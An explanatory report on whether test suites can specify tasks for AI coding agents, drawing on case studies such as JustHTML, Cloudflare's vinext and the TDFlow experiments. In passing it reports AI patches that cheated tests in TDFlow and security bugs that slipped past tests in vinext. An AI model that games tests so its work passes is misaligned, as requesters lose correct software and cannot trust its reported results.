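# Evaluation as specification: is writing a test for the right answer the same as specifying the task for an AI agent?

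## What a test says and what a specification says

Software developers use specifications and tests to define what a program should do. A specification describes the behaviour they want, and a test runs the program on a particular case and checks whether it passes. Human programmers read the specification, ask about anything unclear, and use the tests to catch mistakes. It is less obvious that developers need to write both for an AI agent.

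Simon Willison defined an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). On a programming task, the agent changes the code, runs the tests, and uses the failures to revise the code until every test passes. Anthropic urges users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to supply such a check (*best practices*). Without one, the agent stops when the work looks done, and the user has to notice every mistake.

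Some products merge the instruction with the check. In the "Goal mode" of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the criterion for stopping, according to OpenAI's *Prompting* guide. One sample goal in the guide is to move a program from JavaScript to TypeScript, a stricter related language, so that the app compiles in strict mode without certain shortcuts. A machine can check whether the app compiles, but that check would also pass an app that compiled after losing half its features.

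If a check can guide an agent and signal when it should stop, does the person who wrote the check have anything left to specify?

In this report, *intent* is what the person who sets the task wants, including what they have not said or not yet worked out. A *specification* states which results count as correct, in prose, code or logic. A *test* is an executable check that runs a result on a particular case and returns pass or fail, and a *test suite* is a set of tests, all of which a result must pass. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) counts tests as specifications too, at the lightweight end of a range that extends to proofs. That is reasonable, since every test specifies something, but the dispute is over whether it specifies the task.

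Every test also needs an *oracle*, a source for the right answer. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) give the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, an oracle is needed to confirm that "false" is right. This test checks only 1900, so a function that returns "false" for every year would pass it. The leap-year rule is a specification and covers every year: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400.

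The person who writes the test doesn't need to know the rule, though, and could take the answer from an old calendar for 1900. As *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out, an oracle only has to settle whether a given test should pass, which takes much less than a full specification. As a result, readers cannot tell from a test's text how far to trust it. Mughal and Bilal, who study checks written by language models, note that two checks can look identical even though one rests on a written specification and the other only on the model's guess.

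### Results the requester would accept, and results that pass

Let S be the set of results the requester would accept, and T the set of results that pass the test. In a programming task, a "result" is a whole program, not its output for one input. The claim that the test specifies the task then means that T = S.

Nobody can inspect S directly. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) also model a user's intent as a set in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, and they stress that only the user knows what belongs to it. Even the user cannot tell by looking at a program whether it belongs if they cannot read the programming language.

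T can differ from S in two ways. A *false acceptance* is a result in T but outside S, meaning that it passes the test but the requester would reject it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives a small example. The task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but the only test checks that the program returns "true" for 3, so the program `return n == 3` passes.

A *false rejection* is a result in S but outside T. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the CORE-Bench benchmark marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The benchmark had other faults, such as ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after the company fixed the bugs and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

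False rejections are easy to overlook because a test's author usually has one good answer in mind and checks that it passes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench* that solving a task requires only one valid solution, while a check must accept every valid solution and reject everything else. They had AI agents write the checks. In one customer-service task, about keeping a credit-card customer, the agent listed the permitted operations but left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so its check rejected all nine valid solutions that the researchers tried.

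S also belongs to a particular person or organization. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy on a simulated flight-booking task. It failed the evaluation as written, but in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the user. That is a false rejection for the passenger, but an airline that wrote the policy might well consider the failure correct.

Logicians and testers have names for these errors, but the names conflict. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it rejects no valid program and *complete* if it rejects the wrong ones. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) likewise calls a test unsound when it rejects a conforming program. *Propose, Solve, Verify* reverses these meanings, calling a check sound if it accepts only what is acceptable and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. *Interactive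 Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) also uses "soundness error" for accepting a false claim. The likely reason is that testers use a failed test to show that a program is wrong, whereas provers use a pass to show that something is correct, and each group uses "sound" to mean that those verdicts are true. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

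### Removing duplicates from a list

Lahiri's main example is a seemingly simple request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The list [1,2,3,2,4] could become [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number left, or [1,3,4], with every copy of the repeated number removed. Lahiri writes that a typical language model answers with `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy. The example comes from HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems for language models. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) observe that the problem's written description fits both readings, and that the programmer meant [1,3,4].

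One test settles the matter:

`remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]`

The program that keeps one copy now fails, without anyone having to reword the request. Anthropic makes a similar case for evaluations of agents, arguing that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret the edge cases differently, and that a set of concrete cases resolves the difference.

Many other programs also pass this test, some of them absurd. Suppose the requester wants repeated numbers removed, the remaining numbers kept in their original order, and an empty list returned for an empty list. The table compares the test with a *postcondition* from Lahiri's article. A postcondition relates the output to the input and must hold for every input. This one requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input and no other numbers.

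| Program | Result for [1,2,3,2,4] | Passes the test | Meets the postcondition | Requester accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | [1,2,3,4] | no | no | no |
| Drop repeated numbers, keep the order | [1,3,4] | yes | yes | yes |
| Drop repeated numbers, then sort | [1,3,4] | yes | yes | no |
| Drop repeated numbers, then reverse | [4,3,1] | no | yes | no |
| Drop repeated numbers, crash on an empty list | [1,3,4] | yes | yes | no |
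| Delete every 2 | [1,3,4] | yes | no | no |
| Return [1,3,4] whatever the input | [1,3,4] | yes | no | no |

The sorting program passes the test because 1, 3 and 4 are already in ascending order in the input. It would fail a second test that expects [4,3,1] from [4,2,3,2,1]. The program that crashes on an empty list technically meets the postcondition, because Endres and colleagues define a postcondition as something that holds after any *successful* execution, which excludes crashes.

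The postcondition is no tighter than the test overall, because each leaves different things unconstrained. The test fixes the exact output for one input and puts no constraint on any other. The postcondition covers every list, but it ignores order and would accept repeated elements, as in [1,1,3,4]. Endres and colleagues also count a shorter version as correct. It has only the first half of the condition, so a program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies it. Moving from examples to logic therefore does not by itself make T equal S.

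Programmers have made different choices about order. In ACL2, a system for proving theorems about programs, the function documented in *Remove-duplicates* turns this same list into (1 3 2 4), because it keeps only the later 2. A recipe by Tim Peters returns the items in arbitrary order. *Remove Duplicates*, an exercise from the programming school Hackbright Academy, settles such points with further examples, which show that items stay in order of first appearance, that an empty list gives an empty list, and that the function returns a new list and leaves the old one unchanged. If a requester has never thought about the empty list, S itself is unclear on that point.

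### Three senses of "equivalent"

A test is *logically* equivalent to a specification of the task if T = S, meaning there are no false acceptances and no false rejections. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Yegon Kim calls a check "weak" whenever it is not equivalent to the true standard of correctness. By that definition, nearly every test in this section is weak, and the single duplicates test is very weak.

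The *practical* sense is weaker and requires only that an agent that sees just the test deliver something the requester wanted. The agent has to produce one member of S, without working out exactly what S includes. Given the duplicates test and the name of the function, a capable agent will most likely write the second program in the table, because hardly anyone who understands the name would delete every 2. The agent's knowledge of what people usually want makes up for what the test leaves out.

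A model can also fill a gap in its instructions wrongly. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" on a remote machine that another computer controls. They wanted the file copied from one place to another within the remote machine, but all six models only wrote programs that copied it from the controlling computer. Those programs could all have passed a test that only checked for a file at /path/b.

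False rejections do little practical harm if the agent can read the test and some acceptable result passes. A requester who does not care about order, for example, loses nothing if the test requires a particular one. But if the test is hidden, an agent can follow the instructions perfectly and still fail. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

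A test and a specification can be logically equivalent without being equally useful in practice. Multiplying the proposed factors of a large number shows whether a factorisation is correct, but does not help find the factors.

In the *economic* sense, a test is as good as a specification if little human work remains after someone writes it. Anthropic describes a runnable check as the difference between a session "you watch" and one "you walk away from". O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* describes the alternative, in which a person "becomes the oracle" by reviewing the output, clarifying, asking for changes and reviewing again. Verifier's law is the thesis that AI most readily learns tasks whose results people can easily check. If it is true, even less human work would remain.

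But the saving depends on the requester's trust in the test as well as on the outcome. An agent may deliver exactly the right program, and a requester who knows that the test is weak will still read every line of it. Tightening the test can also remove the saving. For the duplicates task, the requester can easily fix the output for every list by requiring the result to equal `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`. That line is also the program, so the requester who writes it has a complete specification but has saved no work. Someone who needs a throwaway script may accept the program without reading it, even if the test is weak, because a wrong answer would do them little harm.

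### Tests and evaluations

An *evaluation*, or eval, is a set of tasks with a scoring method, used to judge an AI system or its output. People often use the word as a synonym for "test", and Anthropic defines an eval as a test for an AI system. Panayotov (2026), in *Evals are not tests*, an article for the software consultancy JUXT, distinguishes a test, which verifies an obligation, from an evaluation, which estimates a tendency. For example, "a payment above the limit is refused" is an obligation that ordinary code consistently either meets or fails. A language model can answer the same input differently on each run, so developers run it many times and count how often it succeeds.

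Panayotov describes an agent that writes up discrepancies in financial records. A nightly evaluation runs it fifty times on each of six cases and finds that in 298 of 300 write-ups, every figure appears in the record the write-up cites. That 99.3% may be excellent as an estimate of the agent's performance, but if every figure must appear in the cited record, the agent has failed twice. Nor can anyone tell from the average whether today's write-up is one of the bad ones. Panayotov's advice is not to rely on the model for whatever must always hold, but to move it into ordinary tested code or put a tested check on the model's output.

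Evaluators also choose which success rate to report. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A requester who needs one good draft and a company whose customers expect the same service every time would judge this agent very differently.

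Adding a threshold to an evaluation turns it into a test. OpenAI suggests doing this with Codex. The user sets a target score, and the agent rewrites a prompt and reruns the evaluation until the score reaches the target. Here the result under test is the prompt, and T contains every prompt that reaches the target on the evaluation's cases. With a target of 95%, T includes a prompt that always fails on the one case in twenty that the requester cares about most.

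## The case that the test is the specification

Few people claim outright that T = S for their own tests. Supporters point instead to what agents have built with a test suite as their main guide. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes Willison as concluding from recent projects that anyone with thorough enough tests for an open-source library can rebuild it from scratch. The general argument behind this conclusion comes from people who think about how AI systems learn.

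### Checking can be much easier than solving

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out that argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Many tasks take far longer to do than to check, such as a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve but is trivial to check. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people.

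Wei's most useful point for a requester is that preparation can make a task easier to check. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem. Checking someone else's program by reading it is tedious, but anyone with "test cases with ample coverage" can check any solution quickly, as the programming-exercise site LeetCode does. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. With a list of famous Dutch footballers, a marker can accept many answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player" immediately, but still has to look up any name that isn't on the list.

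These examples differ in how close they bring T to S. An answer key for a problem with one numerical answer makes them equal. A marker relying only on the footballer list would reject some correct answers. How close test cases bring T to S depends on how much coverage counts as "ample", which Wei doesn't specify.

From the asymmetry Wei derives verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

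- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A machine can check many solutions at the same time.
- The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. These properties let training use a great many attempts and learn a lot from each.

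Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei also remarks, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The law is also about training, so for someone handing a task to a finished agent, it matters mainly as a prediction that agents will be good at the kinds of task for which people can write tests.

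More importantly, two of the five properties presuppose what is in dispute here. If everyone agrees on what a good solution is, S is already settled, and if the verdict closely tracks quality, T is already close to S. The law describes what happens once somebody has a good test, but it gives no reason to think that a particular test is good.

For some tasks, the test plainly is the specification. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can check that the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon, whose size is exactly what the mathematician wants to minimize. The solution doesn't have to work on unseen cases, because only this one problem matters. It is an open question how many tasks are like this.

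### Specifying the goal instead of the steps

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, presents the same idea by comparing AI with earlier software. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, Karpathy thinks, the best predictor is whether a machine can score attempts at the job. In the summary that O'Reilly quotes, hand-written software "easily automates what you can specify", and AI "what you can verify".

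Karpathy's contrast between specifying and verifying seems to count against the view that a test is a specification, but programmers in the 1980s had to specify the procedure. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Karpathy writes that people now create programs "by specifying objectives", such as accuracy at classifying images or text, and let training find a program that meets them. The person still specifies the result. On a small scale, the duplicates test likewise fixed an output and left the method to the agent.

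Karpathy adds that the system must be able to start a fresh attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. A coding agent with a test suite meets all three conditions because it can restore the old code, rerun the tests in minutes and count the failures.

But an objective can be verifiable and still not be what people want. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that time to the second and train a system to increase it, but a viewer who watches for two more hours may regret it.

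The O'Reilly article also gives an example in which preparing the test would take as much work as the task. The software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some large errors, along with many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed. Only Bray can check those details, so he would have to prepare the test by writing down the facts of his life, which would already be most of the biography.

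### Writing the evaluation before the agent works

Wei and Karpathy assume that somebody can say what success is. Anthropic argues that writing evaluations is how a team finds out whether it can. Its guide to evals recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evaluations for abilities its agent doesn't have yet, then works on the agent until it does well on them. Writing evaluations early forces the team to define success, and product requirements turn naturally into test cases. A team that waits may have to reconstruct its criteria from a system already in use.

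According to the guide, two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a result for each task in the evaluation. Each task should also have a reference solution that passes, which shows that the task is possible and that the grading works. If the experts disagree, the requirement is still too vague, and the team learns this before building anything.

Anthropic's work on web search in Claude.ai illustrates how test cases can specify a task. An evaluation that only checked whether Claude searched when it should would favour a model that searched for almost everything, so the team also wrote cases where Claude shouldn't search. For example, Claude should search for the weather but answer from memory when someone asks who founded Apple. "Search when it's useful" would also have been a specification, but the team would have had to argue about every borderline question.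 The team used the cases to define when Claude should search, though this took many rounds of changing both Claude's instructions and the evaluation.

The guide is less clear about whether evaluations have to come first. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks "drawn from real failures", which don't exist until something has run. Claude Code started with quick changes in response to feedback, and Anthropic added evaluations later. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, also waited until it had a widely used agent, and then built its evaluation system in three months. These stories suggest that evaluations help whenever a team adds them, but none compares a team that wrote them first with a similar team that didn't.

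### An HTML parser built against thousands of tests

The best evidence for the view comes from projects whose tests already existed. *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (Stenström, 2025) describes using AI agents to build one such project, an HTML parser in Python. An HTML parser reads the text of a web page and turns it into a tree of headings, paragraphs and other elements.

Well-formed HTML is easy to parse, but much of the HTML on the web is malformed, and the HTML standard specifies how a parser must handle it. The public html5lib-tests collection contains thousands of test cases with the correct results. One of them is `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes the bold text before the paragraph inside it and then closes italics that were never opened. Some of the standard's rules would be very hard to guess, such as the "Noah's Ark" clause, which limits a parser to three identical formatting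 elements in certain situations.

Stenström told the agent to keep working without asking questions. The first version passed less than 1% of the tests. Rounds of fixes brought that to about 30%, and the parser reached 100% after the code was reorganised and a better model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was released. The final parser is about 3,000 lines long and passes more than 8,500 tests. Stenström reports that html5lib, the reference implementation, passes only 88% of them, and that lxml, one of the most popular Python parsers, passes 1%.

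Stenström could not have written the algorithm, did not follow all of the agent's choices, and still doesn't know how to solve the hardest parsing problems, but obtained a program that gets those cases right. In practice, the tests were equivalent to a specification, even for a difficult task.

But Stenström also wanted things that the tests didn't check. The first parser to pass them all was three times slower than html5lib, which is already slow. The agent rewrote part of it in Rust, a faster language, but this barely brought it up to html5lib's speed. Stenström then discovered html5ever, an existing Rust parser that was both fast and very correct, and almost deleted the project. A thin Python wrapper around html5ever might have been enough, but its users would have had to install binary files, which Stenström didn't want. So the agent started again in pure Python, this time consulting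 html5ever's code. The new version passed every test but was still slower than html5lib. To make it faster, Stenström had to give the agent a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, and a collection of 100,000 popular web pages. In effect this was another test, for a requirement that became clear only after the parser had passed the original ones.

Later Stenström took the idea that the tests are the specification literally. A coverage tool showed that the tests never ran large parts of the code. The reasoning was that the tests covered "everything important", so the agent could delete those parts. The code that builds the tree shrank from 786 lines to 453 and ran faster.

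Stenström worried about having removed too much, so he had the agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates random broken HTML. The fuzzer made the parser crash. The account doesn't make clear whether the deletions caused the crashes or the parser had always had them. Either way, the parser had passed the test suite but still crashed on other pages. The agent fixed each crash and added a test for it, until the parser handled three million generated pages without crashing.

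All this took a couple of months of spare time. The agent wrote all the code, while Stenström reviewed it, designed the interface that other programmers would use, and overruled bad decisions. Stenström writes, "The agent did the typing; I did the thinking", but he evidently didn't work out how to parse HTML himself.

Others then reused the same suite. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, took four and a half hours to produce a version that passes 9,200 tests. The tests alone don't explain that speed, because Willison also used a newer model and had Stenström's finished parser to translate and an interface to copy.

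Willison notes in *swift-justhtml* that developers also built versions in OCaml and Swift, and reports a speed comparison. The JavaScript parser took 1,035 milliseconds, the Swift one 1,313 and the Python one 4,189, against 303 for html5ever. Much of that gap comes from the languages, but a requester who cares about speed would not consider these parsers interchangeable, even though their developers all worked from the same test suite.

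### A web framework rebuilt in a week

The hosting company Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Its rival Cloudflare wanted Next.js sites to run easily on its own servers. In February 2026, Cloudflare announced vinext, which offers the Next.js programming interface on top of a different build tool, Vite. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineering manager directed the work, that Claude wrote almost every line and that using it cost about $1,100. Cloudflare had tried once before and failed, and teams at other companies had also failed.

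Faulkner gives much of the credit to the thousands of Next.js tests, saying that porting them "gave us a specification we could verify against mechanically". For each small task Faulkner defined, Claude wrote the code and tests, and Faulkner merged the code if the tests passed. If they failed, Claude got the error messages and tried again. By the time of the announcement, vinext had more than 1,700 ordinary tests and 380 that ran in a browser.

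Only part of that suite came from Next.js. Claude wrote other tests along with the code, and their expected results came from its own idea of how Next.js behaves. Faulkner says Claude sometimes confidently built something that did not match the real framework. Faulkner had to correct its course regularly and made the decisions about architecture and priorities, starting with a couple of hours of planning with Claude.

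The tests were also only one of several things the project relied on. Next.js has extensive documentation, which the model had learned in training. Vite handled much of the hard engineering, and the model was good enough to keep a large program consistent. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much worse if any one of these had been missing. His claim is more modest than Willison's, and vinext supports it better.

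At launch, vinext covered 94% of the Next.js interface. It couldn't yet prepare static pages in advance, a feature Faulkner had deliberately left for later. The announcement called vinext experimental but also mentioned customers "running it in production". Gergely Orosz points out that the example it gave was a beta site.

The worst gaps were ones Faulkner hadn't planned. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal examined the code with an AI tool from their security company, Hacktron, and confirmed 24 findings by hand. In the most serious one, if two people used a site at the same moment, their requests could get mixed up and one could receive the other's login session. The tests missed this because they sent one request at a time.

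Another finding was that vinext served one user's data to others. To save time, a framework can store a response and reuse it for the next visitor, which is dangerous if the response contains personal data. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, Next.js has a rule that prevents this, but the rule grew out of incidents on live sites and is in neither the documentation nor the tests, so Claude could not learn it from the suite.

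Hacktron sells this kind of audit, so it has an interest in alarming results. But Vercel's security team independently found a few of the same bugs, and Cloudflare fixed them. The bugs also reveal a weakness in Wei's essay, which uses a website like Instagram as an example of something that is hard to build but that any layperson can quickly check. A layperson trying a vinext site alone would have found that it worked, because the session bug appeared only with a second visitor.

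Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced vinext 1.0 at the end of September and described it as ready for production. The first version took a week, and getting from there to 1.0 took seven months.

### The old program as an oracle

Besides tests, both projects had an existing program that already did the job. Such a *reference implementation* can serve as an oracle, because a developer can run the old and new programs on any input, not just a fixed list of cases, and compare the results.

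A reference program was no help for the duplicates task, because a requester who could write one had already written the program. Reimplementation avoids that problem, because the old program behaves correctly but is unacceptable for some other reason. Stenström rejected html5ever because of the binary files, and Cloudflare objected to the build tools that Next.js depends on. In both cases a nearly complete specification of behaviour was available, and an agent still had real work to do.

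A reference implementation can also contain rules that nobody wrote down, such as the one about stored responses. Sending the same request from two different accounts to both Next.js and vinext would have revealed the difference. But an oracle only supplies the answer for a test case, and a person or a fuzzer still has to come up with the case.

The old program may be wrong, too. html5lib fails 12% of the tests, so an agent that copied it faithfully would have failed them as well. Stenström could tell because there was a test suite to compare it with. Vinext, however, was meant as a drop-in replacement for Next.js. Site owners want their sites to keep working as before, so the new version may have to reproduce even the odd behavior of Next.js.

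### How much tests add to a written request

These stories can't show what an agent would have done without the tests. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. Each problem pairs an *issue*, which describes a bug or a missing feature, with human-written tests that check the repair. An agent normally sees only the issue, and the benchmark runs the tests afterwards. Han and colleagues also gave the tests to their system, TDFlow.

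TDFlow divides the work among several agents. One agent reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages. It then looks through the project's files and proposes a patch, a set of changes to the code. If the patch has formatting faults, another agent repairs it. TDFlow then runs all the tests, including older ones that should still pass. For each failure, it starts a separate agent, which steps through the program with a debugger and reports what went wrong. The first agent uses these reports to write a new patch, and the process runs for up to ten rounds. If there are no human-written tests, TDFlow first writes its own from the issue.

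| Tests that TDFlow worked from | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Human-written, no debugging agents | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Its own | 68.0% | $4.12 |
| Its own, counting only problems where all of them were valid | 93.3% | not reported |

The figure for TDFlow's own tests is 69.8% in the paper's introduction but 68.0% in its results table and text. The percentages probably don't all refer to the same number of problems. TDFlow couldn't run 45 of the 500, and 94.3% fits 429 out of 455, while 68.0% fits 340 out of 500. Even if all 45 counted as failures, TDFlow would still solve 86% of the problems with human tests, compared with 68% with its own.

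TDFlow scored 94.3% with human-written tests, working from the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded. The score shows that TDFlow can reach T, but it gives little evidence about whether the repairs were in S. Three programmers did look for patches that cheated, and found seven in 800 runs. When TDFlow wrote its own tests, its repairs still had to pass tests it had never seen. So some of the 26-point gap comes from whether TDFlow could see the tests it had to pass.

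The human tests may have helped because they contained information missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message, or only because they showed the agent when it was wrong. The 93.3% figure supports the second explanation. Han and colleagues call a test valid if it fails on the original code and passes once the developers' own repair is in place. When all of TDFlow's own tests were valid, it did almost as well as with human tests. It had written those tests from the issue and the project's code, so they couldn't have contained anything that only the developers knew. The researchers conclude that it makes no difference who writes a test, as long as the test is valid.

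That conclusion goes a bit too far. An issue clear enough for a model to write valid tests from is probably also easier than average to fix. To rule out that explanation, we would want TDFlow's results on the same problems with human tests and with no tests, but the paper gives neither. On the other problems, the human tests may well have settled what the issue meant. People had checked beforehand that the issues in SWE-bench Verified could be solved from the description alone, which limits how much the descriptions can have left out, though the benchmark has known flaws.

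Invalid tests clearly hurt TDFlow's results. TDFlow may not change a test once it starts the repair, so if it misreads the issue when writing the tests, it will spend up to ten rounds building the wrong thing. Han and colleagues consider this the main reason for its weaker results with its own tests. A test works just like a specification in that the agent builds what the test requires, even when the test is wrong.

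Good tests were not enough for every agent, either. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset, with 300 problems, Han and colleagues gave the human tests to five systems, all using GPT-4.1. TDFlow solved 88.8%, the runner-up, Agentless, solved 61.0%, and the other three solved about half. The researchers adapted the rival systems themselves, and three of them received only the names of the failing tests in their instructions and had to find the code in the project. Still, all five were aiming for the same T, and some often failed to find any member of it.

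### Who paid for the tests

In each of these cases the tests existed before the agent started. Stenström could download html5lib-tests, along with a long and precise standard. Next.js had been in development for about ten years, and Gergely Orosz counted 308,000 lines of tests, against 194,000 for the core of the framework. The tests in SWE-bench came from developers who had already fixed the problem. An agent that receives such tests benefits from what the people who wrote them learned while solving the problem.

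The $1,100 was therefore the price of a new implementation for a company that already had the interface, documentation and tests for free. Orosz estimates that AI made the work at least a hundred times faster, and contrasts this with the gain of roughly 10% that developers report on average. Orosz's explanation is that AI is far more efficient where tests can verify the result. That is probably right, but the people who built Next.js had also made most of the difficult decisions about what it should do, which a developer of a new product would still have to make.

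Han and colleagues hope to extend the saving to new software, with people writing the tests and agents writing the code. They cite a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft, in which test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code, cut defects by up to 90% but lengthened development by up to 35%. They suggest that agents could keep the quality and remove the delay. But they attribute the delay to writing the tests, which they leave to people. An agent can save time on the code, perhaps more than enough to offset the delay, but their experiment didn't measure how long the tests took to write.

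Some software owners already treat their test suites as worth protecting. The makers of the database SQLite publish its core tests but sell access to the most thorough suite, TH3. After vinext appeared, the makers of the drawing tool tldraw announced as a joke that they would move its tests to a private repository. Orosz thought the move would make plenty of sense, because a competitor with an agent could use a public suite to build a replacement.

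## The case that a test only samples the specification

More than 2,000 tests missed the bug that mixed up two visitors' sessions in vinext. People who hold an older view of testing would expect such misses, because they think no number of tests can equal a specification when each test covers only one of the cases it applies to. They want requesters to write stronger statements than tests, and some of those statements come close to specifying the whole task.

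### A circuit that would take 10,000 years to test

Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic version of the argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs of integers (about 18 quadrillion), at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers who treat the circuit as a black box can therefore only do what Dijkstra called "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

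The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Dijkstra adds that programmers shouldn't have to know, because they want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers. The circuit therefore has to get every product right.

Dijkstra summed this up by saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that this is not always true, because a tester can try every input if a function has a finite set of them. As the multiplier shows, this helps little when the set is large.

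The argument applies to programs treated as black boxes. Someone who looks inside a program can reason about all its inputs together, and Dijkstra wanted programmers to structure their programs to make this possible. That doesn't help a person who hands the whole job to an agent and never reads the code. A machine can do the reasoning instead only if it has a precise statement to check the program against.

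### Fifteen test cases and little else

In *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering at ETH Zürich, turned Dijkstra's remark into the principle that tests are no substitute for specifications. He was objecting to some programmers' conclusion from test-driven development that they are. He argues that even a million tests are only instances, and he blames several software disasters on extreme cases that nobody had thought of. He concedes that specifications can miss cases too, but says that writing one at least requires an effort to generalise.

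Meyer illustrates the point with a quiz in *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog. A function gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5, and the reader has to work out what it gives for 6. Most people would say 36, because the values are squares. Meyer offers 34, from the formula −10 + 5x + |2x − 3| + |2x − 7|, which also matches all six values. For the input 1,000, squaring gives 1,000,000 and Meyer's formula gives 8,980. An answer of 34 for 6 would rule out squaring, but it wouldn't establish Meyer's formula, because other formulas also fit those seven values.

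Meyer concludes that every function that fits the values is an equally good candidate, which is logically right. In practice, a person or a language model would guess squares and usually be correct, because someone who writes down those six values almost always has squares in mind. Such a guess is wrong when the intended rule has an exception that the examples miss. For example, if a requester tests a leap-year function on every year from 1901 to 2099, the rule "divisible by 4" passes all 199 tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

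Early in Meyer's career, his employer asked him to evaluate a system a contractor had built. The contract used 15 test cases as the specification. The program handled all 15 perfectly and did little else, and his employer had to pay.

He noticed a milder version of the problem when a small-business owner near him tried to use an insurance website. The site had one path for employees and another for administrators, and she was both. Its designers had apparently thought of two typical users without asking what should happen in general.

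Meyer also argues that tests can be derived from a specification, even automatically, but that a specification can't be derived from tests without human intervention. Panayotov describes a project in which the team turned a bank's written policy into a specification and derived sixty tests from it before adding any AI agent. One test requires the system to escalate a case that has an amendment under way, even if the discrepancy is within the permitted tolerance. Someone making up examples would probably not have thought of that combination. Panayotov suspects that most teams that depend heavily on evaluations do so because they never worked out what must always be true.

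The claim about the opposite direction is partly out of date, because a language model can now read six values and propose a general rule without human help. But it can't confirm from the values alone that the rule is the intended one.

### Stronger specifications for AI

Meyer applied the argument to AI in *AI for software engineering* (2025). He considers writing prompts a form of requirements engineering, the work of stating what a system should do. Teams have always got by with requirements that were incomplete or slightly wrong, because they could rely on programmers' common sense. Meyer worries that an AI tool will build what the requirements say, "rightly or wrongly". Agents have more common sense than this suggests, as the duplicates task illustrated, but they still fill some gaps wrongly.

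Meyer also borrows an argument about program size from Dijkstra. If a program has 1,000 modules and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 37%. With 5,000 modules, it is below 1%. How much this matters depends on whether one faulty module ruins the whole program. Meyer thinks it nearly does in professional software, where a program either works or is useless. But people used Vinext while it still had serious bugs, which suggests that faulty programs can be useful more often than Meyer allows.

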